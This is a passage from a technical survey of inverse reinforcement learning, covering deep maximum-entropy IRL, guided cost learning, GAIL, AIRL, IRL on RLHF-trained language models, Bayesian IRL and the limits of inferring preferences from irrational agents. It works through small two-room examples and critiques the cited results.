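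Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed strategy is enough to guarantee that the leader will choose well. Their algorithm therefore varies the leader's strategy to learn more about the follower's reward. Over K rounds, the leader's loss relative to the best strategy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, and they prove that no method can shrink it faster in the hardest cases. The result covers games in which each round is a single move and the reward is linear in known features.

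### What no number of experts reveals

Some parts of a reward can't be inferred from an expert's behavior in any environment. Suppose the weather outside the two-room building changes from day to day, and the expert gets an extra reward of 5 when it is sunny. Nothing the expert does affects the weather, so the extra reward is the same for every policy and doesn't influence the expert's choices. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value. They prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts can determine the reward, even up to a constant.

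This ambiguity is often harmless, and Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for when it is. Observing experts in two environments is enough to plan for a third if an expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. Any reward that fits the first two experts then produces the right policy in the third.

They tested this on a grid in which wind pushes the agent an extra step. The reward was never fully determined, but after four experts, each facing a different distribution of wind directions, further experts added no information. The recovered reward still led to the right policy for new wind distributions. The reward assigned to the weather would matter if the agent could later control the weather or move to a sunnier place.

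Restricting the reward can remove even this ambiguity. In another test, Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. The model had 400 states, and two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the 799 needed. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The two environments now determined all three weights exactly. The reward had no free constant, because no weighted sum of these features has the same non-zero value in every state and action.

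## Maximum entropy with neural-network rewards

In the simulated firm, three well-chosen features were enough to determine the reward completely. It is much harder to know which features to list for a robot arm pouring almonds into a cup. From 2015, researchers therefore replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, a flexible function with thousands of adjustable weights.

The maximum-entropy likelihood stays the same, and its gradient changes only slightly. With linear features, the gradient was the expert's feature counts minus the model's. With a network, the observer takes the expert's visits to each state minus the model's, multiplies the difference by the derivative of that state's reward with respect to the network's weights, and adds up the results. Markus Wulfmeier, Peter Ondruska and Ingmar Posner proposed this in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*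 (2015). They still had to solve the whole MDP for each gradient, and researchers who later scaled up the approach noted that the three had tested it only on small, artificial problems.

A network that receives the room and the action can represent every reward that fits the noisy expert, including the one that fails after the electrician swaps the wiring. All these rewards have the same likelihood, so which one training reaches depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and any penalties the designer adds.

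### Estimating the partition function from samples

A robot arm has a continuum of possible paths, so no algorithm can list them to compute the partition function Z, and the designer often doesn't know the dynamics either. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from sampled paths. They worked with costs instead of rewards and minimised

(1/N) Σ c(τᵢ) + log [(1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)].

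The first sum covers the N demonstrations, and the second covers M paths that the robot samples with probability density q. Dividing by q corrects for some paths being more likely to be sampled than others. Suppose the robot makes a single choice between action a, for which exp(−c) is 9, and action b, for which it is 1, so Z is 10. If the sampler picks each action half the time, a sample of action a contributes 9/0.5 = 18 and a sample of action b contributes 1/0.5 = 2, which average 10. If it picks action a 90% of the time, every sample contributes 10, so one sample is enough to find Z.

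The best sampler therefore picks paths in proportion to exp(−c), but the observer doesn't know c yet. Guided cost learning improves the two together:

1. Run the robot's current controller and add the resulting paths to the pool of samples.
2. Update the cost network using the demonstrations and the pool.
3. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, with a bonus for entropy.
4. Return to step 1.

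When the batches were small, Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the sampled paths. Otherwise, the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without raising the estimate of Z, so the objective had no minimum. In simulation, their method beat earlier ones that sampled from a fixed distribution, and giving those earlier methods more samples generally didn't help.

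### Two penalties along the path

The cost networks had between 3,000 and 16,000 weights in the simulated tasks, and Finn and colleagues fitted them to at most 40 demonstrations. Penalising large weights was often not enough, because two weights of the same size can affect the cost very differently. They instead penalised the way the cost changes along a path. The first penalty is

Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²,

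where xₜ is the state at step t. It is zero if the cost changes at a constant rate. The second penalty applies only to the demonstrations and should make the cost fall at every step:

Σ [max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]².

As printed, this formula penalises only increases of more than 1. The last sign would have to be a plus to require a fall of at least 1, so the printed sign is probably a misprint.

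Adding a constant to every cost changes neither penalty, but both penalties are lower for some rewards than for others that fit equally well. If the expert moves from room 1 to room 2 and stays there, the first penalty is (R2 − R1)², or 19.3 for the noisy expert's difference of 4.394. It is four times as large if the expert goes from room 2 to room 1 and back. Minimising this penalty therefore brings the two rewards closer together. The second penalty, with the sign corrected, suits an expert who is approaching a goal, but not one who has reached room 2 and enjoys being there, because the cost can't keep falling while the expert stays in the same room.

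Finn and colleagues removed each penalty separately on two simulated tasks, reaching with an arm and inserting a peg into a hole. Without the first penalty, the results were much worse in all four settings, and the arm no longer got the peg into the hole. Without the second, they were worse in three of the four. The demonstrations did not change, so the benefit of the penalties came from their assumptions about how costs behave over time.

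Other assumptions were less visible. The network started as the identity function because simpler costs are "generally preferred", and this improved generalisation. In a task where a robot placed a plate in a dish rack, the cost network received the gripper's position relative to the target slot. This input is raw in that nobody designed a feature such as "the plate is upright", but it already identifies the slot that matters.

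The real-robot experiments also evaluated the policy and the reward separately. The table compares guided cost learning with an earlier method, relative entropy IRL, both using neural-network costs. The last column shows the results after the robot learned a new controller from the finished cost function alone.

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: controller trained with the cost | Guided cost learning: new controller from the finished cost |
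|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

On the pouring task, the learned controller was much better than the cost function learned with it. Finn and colleagues say that on complex tasks the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost. This is sensible if the goal is just to pour almonds, but it gives up the transfer that justified learning a reward. The network did help, since a weighted sum of the same inputs failed at pouring altogether. They also tried to learn costs directly from image pixels, but the problem was "too underdetermined" to succeed.

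### A regulariser on the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave these extra preferences a place in the mathematics. They let the cost be any function of state and action, and added a convex penalty ψ(c), the regulariser. Their version of maximum-entropy IRL is to

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π of {E_π[c] − H(π)} − E_πE[c].

Here πE is the expert's policy, the expectations are discounted totals, and H is the discounted causal entropy. The objective favours a cost under which the expert does well compared with the best alternative, and ψ determines which costs are penalised heavily.

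Ho and Ermon then asked what policy a learner ends up with if it runs reinforcement learning on the resulting cost. The answer uses the occupancy measure ρ, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. For the noisy expert, the counts are 0.99 for a in room 1, 0.11 for b in room 1, 0.81 for a in room 2 and 0.09 for b in room 2. The learner's policy minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π), where ψ*(x) = max over c of [x·c − ψ(c)].

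The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. It is the maximum, over all cost functions, of the learner's cost minus the expert's cost minus the penalty ψ for that cost function. The choice of ψ therefore determines which differences between the learner and the expert count, and how much.

If ψ is constant, every cost function is equally acceptable. An arbitrarily large cost can then magnify a mismatch in even one count, so ψ* is infinite unless all the counts match. The learner must therefore reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly, and only one policy does that. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the general result and attributes the policy's uniqueness to the entropy term.

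The cost is not unique. In the proof, the costs are multipliers that enforce the match, one for each state and action. In the two-room building, every policy's counts satisfy two equations. The time in room 2 is half the total count of a, since each choice of a leads there one step later, and the time in room 1 is 1 plus half the total count of b. A learner that matches the expert's two counts for a therefore also matches the two for b. This makes two of the four constraints redundant and leaves two multipliers free. With n states there are n such equations, and the resulting freedom is the potential shaping that remained in the previous section.

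A constant ψ is also impractical. In a large environment, a finite recording contains only a small part of what the expert might do, and an exact match would rule out everything else. Other choices of ψ, including several that earlier methods used, give looser comparisons.

| Regulariser ψ on the cost | How the learner is compared with the expert |
|---|---|
| Constant | Every count must match exactly |
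| β times the sum of the absolute costs | Every count must match to within β |
| Cost must be a weighted sum of features, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | Euclidean distance between feature expectations |
| Cost must be a weighted average of features | Largest excess in any single feature |

The second row is the L1 penalty from maximum entropy with linear features, here with one feature for each state and action. The third is Abbeel and Ng's comparison, and the fourth is Syed and Schapire's. In the last two rows, ψ is zero for permitted costs and infinite for all others, so restricting the reward is also a form of regularisation. Ho and Ermon use this to explain why the linear methods can fail to imitate an expert. If no permitted cost explains the expert's behaviour well, a learner can't recover that behaviour from any of them.

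### Why the classifier is not a reward

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allowed almost any cost but still worked with limited data. They chose one that requires all costs to be negative and equals the expert's expected discounted total of

−c − log(1 − eᶜ).

This is large when the expert's own actions have costs close to zero, the upper limit. With this ψ, the comparison between the learner and the expert becomes a classification problem:

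ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of {E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))]}.

D is a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the expert. The best classifier's objective value is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy. The policy's reward is −log D, which is higher for actions the classifier attributes to the expert. GAIL adapts this design from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

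Suppose the learner in the two-room building starts by choosing a and b equally often. Its counts are 0.75 for each action in room 1 and 0.25 for each in room 2. For each room and action, the best classifier outputs the learner's count divided by the sum of the learner's and the expert's counts.

| Room and action | Reward at the start | Reward once the learner matches the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1, a | 0.842 | 0.693 |
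| Room 1, b | 0.137 | 0.693 |
| Room 2, a | 1.445 | 0.693 |
| Room 2, b | 0.307 | 0.693 |

At first, the reward is useful because it favors a and room 2. But it describes how this particular learner differs from the expert, and those differences disappear as the learner improves. Once the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere and the reward is the same for everything. A new learner trained only on this final reward would have no reason to prefer either room, even under the old wiring.

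If the objective also includes an entropy term, the learner doesn't quite match the expert, so the classifier retains some information about how they differ. The remaining reward is just strong enough to keep the learner's policy from changing at that entropy weight. Ho and Ermon used this term in only one of their nine tasks.

None of this is a defect if the goal is imitation. On simulated walking and running tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Two methods with linear costs did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert on the true reward.

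### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the classifier but changed its form so that a reward would survive. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the classifier estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

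The learner's action probability π(a | s) is known, so training only has to find f. When the learner matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this implies exp(f) = π(a | s). So f is the log-policy reward, under which an agent copies the expert's action probabilities regardless of how the environment is wired.

Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the environment of the demonstrations. To disentangle it, they gave f a fixed structure:

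f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the candidate reward and depends only on the state. The other two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential, and absorb whatever part of f comes from planning ahead. In the two-room building, matching the noisy expert requires

g(1) + 0.5h(2) − h(1) = −0.105 for a in room 1

g(1) + 0.5h(1) − h(1) = −2.303 for b in room 1

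g(2) + 0.5h(2) − h(2) = −0.105 for a in room 2

g(2) + 0.5h(1) − h(2) = −2.303 for b in room 2.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives h(2) − h(1) = 4.394. The other lines then give g(2) − g(1) = 4.394, which is correct if the noisy expert's true reward is (0, 4.394). Setting g(1) to 0 gives h = (4.605, 8.999), the soft values from the maximum-entropy calculation. If g could also depend on the action, then for any h, some g would satisfy the equations, and the ambiguity would return. The classifier makes the calculation feasible in large environments, but the restriction on g determines which reward the method recovers.

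### When a state-only reward is recoverable

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic and the environment satisfies their decomposability condition. The condition requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The two-room building satisfies the condition because room 1 leads to both rooms.

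The condition fails on a chessboard where the agent must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Each move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent stands on white every second step whatever it does. If the agent could also stay where it is, the condition would hold.

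Fu and colleagues also state a more general theorem that isn't restricted to deterministic transitions. If the true and inferred rewards both depend only on the state, and the decomposability condition holds, the inferred reward should lead to the right policy under any dynamics. Rolland and colleagues' rank test for state-only rewards reveals a gap in this theorem. Suppose faulty wiring makes both actions lead to each room with probability 0.5. The rooms are still linked, so the decomposability condition holds. But the agent can't influence where it goes, so a soft-optimal expert chooses a and b equally often whatever the rewards are. The two transition matrices are identical, so their difference has rank 0, but the test requires rank 1. An observer could infer (1, 0) for an expert whose reward is (0, 1), and the inferred reward would lead to the wrong policy once someone repaired the wiring.

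The mistake in the proof is the conclusion that all possible next states must have the same potential. With random transitions, only the average potential of the next state has to be the same for every action. The decomposability condition concerns which states the agent might reach, but identifying the reward depends on how much the agent's actions change the probabilities of reaching those states.

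Even where the condition is sufficient, it can't confirm that the true reward depends only on the state. If the noisy expert likes action a for its own sake, AIRL with a state-only g still infers (0, 4.394) and wrongly predicts a switch to b after the electrician's visit.

### Transfer to a new maze and an injured ant

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on small random MDPs with 16 states and four actions. It recovered the true reward when the learned reward depended only on the state, but a shaped one when it also depended on the action. When they changed the transition probabilities, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random. The proof for deterministic environments doesn't cover this result, because the transitions were random. However, randomly drawn transition matrices nearly always give the agent enough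 influence to pass the rank test.

In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze with a wall that moved between training and testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently guided the point to the goal. The alternatives led the point along the old route, which was now blocked.

In the third, AIRL learned a reward from an ant running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so that it needed a different gait, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. Their comparison included a version of guided cost learning that classified whole paths.

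| Method | Score of the injured ant |
|---|---|
| Path classifier, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Path classifier, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Policy copied from GAIL | −58.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, while the other learned methods didn't move it forwards at all. This is strong evidence that the reward captured more than the original gait. The ant still scored only 41% of what it scored with the true reward. The path classifier gained almost nothing from the state-only restriction, probably because it had trouble learning even the original task.

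Restricting the reward to states can worsen imitation when the environment stays the same. With 50 demonstrations for each task, AIRL with a state-action reward imitated about as well as GAIL. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal, it scored 1839.8, but only 891.9 with a state-only reward, probably because the true reward there also depends on actions, for example through a penalty for effort. Designers therefore have to choose between a state-only reward, which helps transfer, and a state-action reward, which fits more experts. *oIRL* (2020), which extends AIRL to policies made up of several sub-policies, says adversarial methods have had only "some success" in separating rewards from dynamics.

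### Rewards behind a language model's outputs

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards a model for outputs that people prefer, usually as predicted by a second model. An auditor who has only the trained model may want to know what its training rewarded.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) treat each output as a single choice, so there are no transitions to model. Potential shaping is therefore no longer a problem, but many rewards can still rank the outputs the same way. They write that earlier studies by Joselowitz and colleagues and by Sun and van der Schaar had this ambiguity because they weighted every comparison equally. Their method, failure-aware IRL, gives extra weight to comparisons that the current reward ranks incorrectly or scores as nearly tied.

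They first trained four small language models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. An existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so the true reward was available for checking. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of responses to prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Each pair contains one response from before the training and one from after it, and the method treats the response from the trained model as preferred.

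A small neural network, trained with either a margin loss or a maximum-entropy loss, then assigned a reward to each response. The method flagged pairs as failures if their difference in reward fell below a threshold. When toxicity labels were available, it also flagged responses whose reward had the wrong sign for their label. It then added a second reward function to the first, using a larger required margin or a sharper entropy loss for the flagged pairs.

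The table gives the results for the 410-million-parameter model. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward separates toxic from harmless text, and 1 is perfect. STARC measures the distance from the true reward after removing differences in scale and added constant, so lower is better. The STARC distance between the two-room rewards (0, 1) and (−1, 1) would be 0.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
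| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware margin, with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware entropy, with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware margin, without labels | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware entropy, without labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the lowest STARC error, but their table shows the opposite. Both versions without labels classify better than the corresponding standard method but are further from the true reward. The versions that came closer used toxicity labels, which give additional information about the true reward, so the improvement in the last column can't come from the pairs alone.

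Patel and colleagues also prove that the stricter requirements shrink the feasible reward set, and conclude that these requirements reduce ambiguity. The proof is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow for the margin version. In the two-room building, raising the required difference R2 − R1 from 0.8 to 1.6 excludes (0, 1) but allows (0, 2), which is the same reward on a larger scale. More generally, any reward that ranks every pair correctly will satisfy any margin if multiplied by a large enough number. STARC doesn't depend on scale, so by this measure the larger margin excludes none of those rewards. Patel and colleagues also report less variation between training runs, but the STARC values in their table vary more for all four failure-aware versions than for the standard methods.

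The practical results are better. On 10,000 human-labelled comments, the failure-aware reward was right on 1,001 that standard maximum-entropy IRL got wrong, and wrong on 457 that the standard method got right. Patel and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train a fresh copy of a 360-million-parameter model. Its rate of toxic outputs fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% with standard IRL and 4% with the true reward. Several different rewards may reduce toxicity equally well on similar prompts, so this test can't establish which reward the original training used.

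When few pairs contrasted a toxic response with a harmless one, every method recovered the true reward less accurately, and failure-aware IRL performed about as well as the standard methods or slightly worse. Two harmless responses may still differ in length or politeness, so a method that puts extra weight on near-ties can learn a preference unrelated to toxicity.

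## Priors over rewards and over the expert's rationality

The methods described so far return a single reward, even when many others explain the expert's behavior equally well. Bayesian IRL instead gives every candidate reward a probability. The observer starts with a prior, which is how plausible each reward seems before any demonstration, and updates it on the demonstrations using Bayes' theorem to get a posterior. Ramachandran and Amir developed this approach for MDPs with state-only rewards in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

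### From actions to a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise its total reward and follows a fixed policy. Each recorded choice is then separate evidence about the reward, with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, a′)),

where Q* again assumes optimal behaviour after the first action, and the sum is over all actions a′. This is the action-based model with the label bias described earlier, plus a parameter α for the observer's confidence in the expert. An expert with α = 0 acts at random, and one with a very large α hardly ever errs. To get the posterior, the observer multiplies these probabilities together, multiplies the result by the prior P(R), and rescales so that the total is 1.

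The sum in the denominator depends on R, although Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant in their formula for the posterior. In the two-room building, adding c to both rewards raises every Q* by 2c, so with a constant denominator the posterior would favour high rewards for both rooms whatever the expert did.

When the denominator is included, the log odds of a over b are α × 0.5 × (R2 − R1) in either room. The likelihood therefore depends only on R2 − R1, so any information in the posterior about the level of the rewards comes from the prior.

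### What the prior adds

When there is no other information, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent, citing the principle of maximum entropy, which they apply to the rewards rather than to behaviour. They suggest a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax for an observer with no idea of the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero if most states probably have negligible rewards.

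For planning tasks with a few valuable goals, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range. Its density is symmetric, however, so high rewards are as likely as low ones. The paper also uses an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to correlate the rewards of neighbouring states.

If the observer has a very long recording of the noisy expert and sets α to 1, it knows that the difference R2 − R1 is 4.394. The prior then determines how the posterior mean divides this difference between the rooms.

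| Prior | Posterior mean (R1, R2) |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians, mean 0, equal variances | (−2.197, 2.197) |
| Independent Gaussians, mean 5, equal variances | (2.803, 7.197) |
| Independent Gaussians, mean 0, variance 1 for room 1 and 9 for room 2 | (−0.439, 3.955) |
| Uniform between 0 and 5 for each room | (0.303, 4.697) |

The first two rows match the answers that gradient ascent gave when it started from (0, 0) and (5, 5). The sum and difference of two independent Gaussian variables with equal variances are independent, so learning R2 − R1 doesn't change the observer's belief about R1 + R2, however much behaviour the recording contains. If each room's reward has a prior standard deviation of 10, unlimited data reduce that only to 7.07.

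With unequal variances, the observer's belief about the sum does change. The observer was more certain about room 1 and so attributes most of the difference to room 2, although the expert's behaviour contains no evidence for this division.

With the first prior, the posterior at least shows how uncertain the level of the rewards remains, which a single reward would not show. If the expert is perfect and always chooses a, the size of the difference between the two rooms' rewards also depends on the prior. If each room's reward has a prior standard deviation of 1, the most probable difference is 5.6 after 100 choices of a and about 13 after 10,000.

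### Why use the posterior mean

An observer who needs a single reward can choose the one that minimises expected error. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, and the posterior median minimises expected absolute error. Another common choice is the most probable reward under the posterior. With a Laplace prior, the counterpart of the L1 penalty, Ramachandran and Amir equate this reward with the one Ng and Russell's method selects.

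Several rewards can tie for most probable. For the noisy expert, a Laplace prior with equal scales leaves the same kind of tie as the L1 penalty, while the posterior mean is the single reward (−2.197, 2.197). Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the posterior often has several peaks, and one peak may represent it poorly. The mean can also represent it poorly, since it may lie between peaks, where the probability is low.

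The argument for the mean is stronger when the goal is a policy. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value.

Suppose an observer of the three-room building thinks the rewards (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1) are equally likely. Their mean is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), and the best policy for the mean is to stay in room 1, although that is not the best policy for either candidate. From room 1, staying earns 1.2 under either candidate. Going to room 2 and staying there earns 1.6 under the first and 0.6 under the second, an average of 1.1.

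Ramachandran and Amir claim that this policy minimises the expected loss however one combines the losses from different starting states. Their proof minimises each state's expected loss separately, which is enough if the losses are summed but not if, say, only the largest counts. Minimising an expected loss also doesn't suit someone who cares most about bad outcomes, so *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the user choose between the expected return and a risk-averse criterion.

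### Sampling from the posterior

The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate its mean from samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves between reward functions on a grid:

1. Start from a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps.
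4. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability, move there. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities.
5. Return to step 2, and average the rewards visited.

The algorithm keeps track of the policy so that it doesn't have to solve the whole MDP again for every new reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, N states and Rmax of order 1/N, the walk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

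They argue that the small Rmax is harmless because multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards while keeping α fixed also makes the assumed expert more random. Under the proof's conditions, the whole recording can change the relative probability of two rewards by at most a constant factor, regardless of the number of states. The guarantee therefore covers posteriors that stay fairly close to the prior.

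*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces sampling with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. It also chooses the next demonstration's starting state to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. In the two-room building, a demonstration from either starting state would give no information about R1 + R2.

### Experiments with simulated experts

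Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from independent Gaussians. Their two simulated experts were a reinforcement learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy and an agent that maximised its reward over a limited number of future steps. With a uniform prior, Bayesian IRL came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value under that reward.

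The second result is better evidence than the first because the distance between two rewards depends partly on their arbitrary scale and constant. Neither expert followed the assumed exponential formula exactly, so the test also shows that the method tolerates some error in its model of the expert.

Another experiment used generated adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Neighbouring states in these games often have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. The Ising prior gave significantly more accurate rewards than uniform or Gaussian priors because it used this knowledge of how the games work.

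### Rationality and the scale of the reward

Like the entropy weight, α can't be separated from the scale of the reward, because the noisy expert's behaviour determines only the product of α and R2 − R1. An α of 1 with a reward difference of 4.394 predicts the same behaviour as an α of 2 with a difference of 2.197. The observer can't distinguish an expert with a strong preference who often makes mistakes from one with a weaker preference who is more careful.

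Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong α leaves the inferred order of all policies correct, so the error is often harmless. The reward's scale still matters if someone combines the reward with a penalty in fixed units, as in the earlier example.

A single value of α may also not be enough. A person showing a robot how to carry a cup may ignore its distance from a laptop because they don't care about it or because they didn't think of it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot request further demonstrations in which the person pays attention to particular features. It assigns high rationality to those features and low rationality to the rest, and assumes that the reward is the same in both sets of demonstrations. The inference then depends on people paying attention to the features the robot asked about.

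The noisy expert's demonstrations also fit α = −1 with a difference of −4.394. An expert with these values would prefer room 1 but tend to choose the worse action. Bayesian IRL excludes this possibility by assuming that α is positive, but the demonstrations can't confirm that assumption.

### An expert with an unknown planner

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. For example, they tend to underestimate how long a task will take. A student who starts a paper early, works through the night and still misses the deadline probably didn't want to miss it. To infer what the student wants, an observer needs to know how the student plans.

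Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer when the expert's rationality is unknown too. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and looks for pairs where p(R) equals that policy. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy.

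The table lists five pairs that fit the perfect expert in the two-room building. The last column gives the action each pair predicts in room 1 if the electrician swaps the wiring and the planner stays the same.

| Planner | Reward | Action after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted total | (0, 1) | b |
| Minimises the discounted total | (0, −1) | b |
| Always takes a | Zero everywhere | a |
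| Maximises the immediate reward | 1 for a, 0 for b | a |
| Minimises the immediate reward | −1 for a, 0 for b | a |

Seeing the expert switch to b would rule out the last three pairs as written. But if the observer counts the wiring as part of the state, the policy becomes "a under the old wiring, b under the new", and three new pairs constructed the same way fit it. The first two pairs predict the same behaviour under any wiring, so watching the expert in more environments can't separate them, although it did resolve other ambiguities. A robot that inferred (0, −1) and tried to help would keep the expert out of room 2.

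Without any assumption about the planner, the observer can't even limit the possible loss much. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result that, for any policy, some reward makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss. In the two-room building with rewards between −1 and 1, always taking b loses 2 under (−1, 1), and always taking a loses 2 under (1, −1). Tossing a coin once to choose between the two has an expected loss of 1 in either case, which is the best guarantee available.

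### Does simplicity help?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits yields the policy by applying the planner to the reward. This takes only a short extra program, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
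2. A short program can also turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity.
3. Another short program turns any pair (p, R) into one with the opposite reward, by reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward. The two pairs have similar complexity.
4. A pair that agrees with human judgements about goals and mistakes contains much more information than the policy, so it is more complex than the degenerate pairs.

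The first three steps hold if the programming language can express these operations briefly. Designing a language that gives the intended pair a one-character name would just build the answer into the language. A more serious limit is that "similar complexity" allows a constant difference. A simplicity prior typically halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference changes the probability by a factor of about 1,000. The theorem doesn't determine which of two opposite pairs gets this advantage, and there is no general reason it should be the intended one.

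Step 4 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine or chocolate. People disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their own minds. Philosophers and economists have looked for a general way to separate goals from mistakes but have not agreed on one.

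The details about wine and chocolate are weak support, because the policy already contains their effects on behaviour. Disagreement shows that describing people's judgements takes extra information, but those judgements could be wrong about what drives the behaviour. If the brain does combine something like a reward with something like a planner, the shortest description of a person's behaviour may include both. The intended pair could then be about as simple as the policy.

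Even so, simplicity would produce a near-tie between the intended pair and the others. The conjecture is needed only for the stronger claim that simplicity favours the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours maximising the immediate reward. Penalising long running times also doesn't rule out the planner that always takes action a.

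They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible goal or reasonable planning. Evidence from inside the agent might help. They imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet either to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing. The observer could tell which from her algorithm, if the observer knows what its variables stand for.

### Learning the expert's mistakes

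In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions. Both their algorithms assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They model the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy.

The first algorithm also assumes that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, then keeps it fixed while inferring the rewards in the others. The second doesn't require any known rewards, but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

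Shah and colleagues used random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Their six simulated people were an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, two who overvalued immediate rewards, and two who misjudged the chance of slipping. Each also had a noisy version. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an agent obtained by planning optimally for the inferred reward, averaged over the six noiseless and six noisy versions.

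| How the observer models the person | Noiseless | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on noisily rational behaviour | 75% | 85% |
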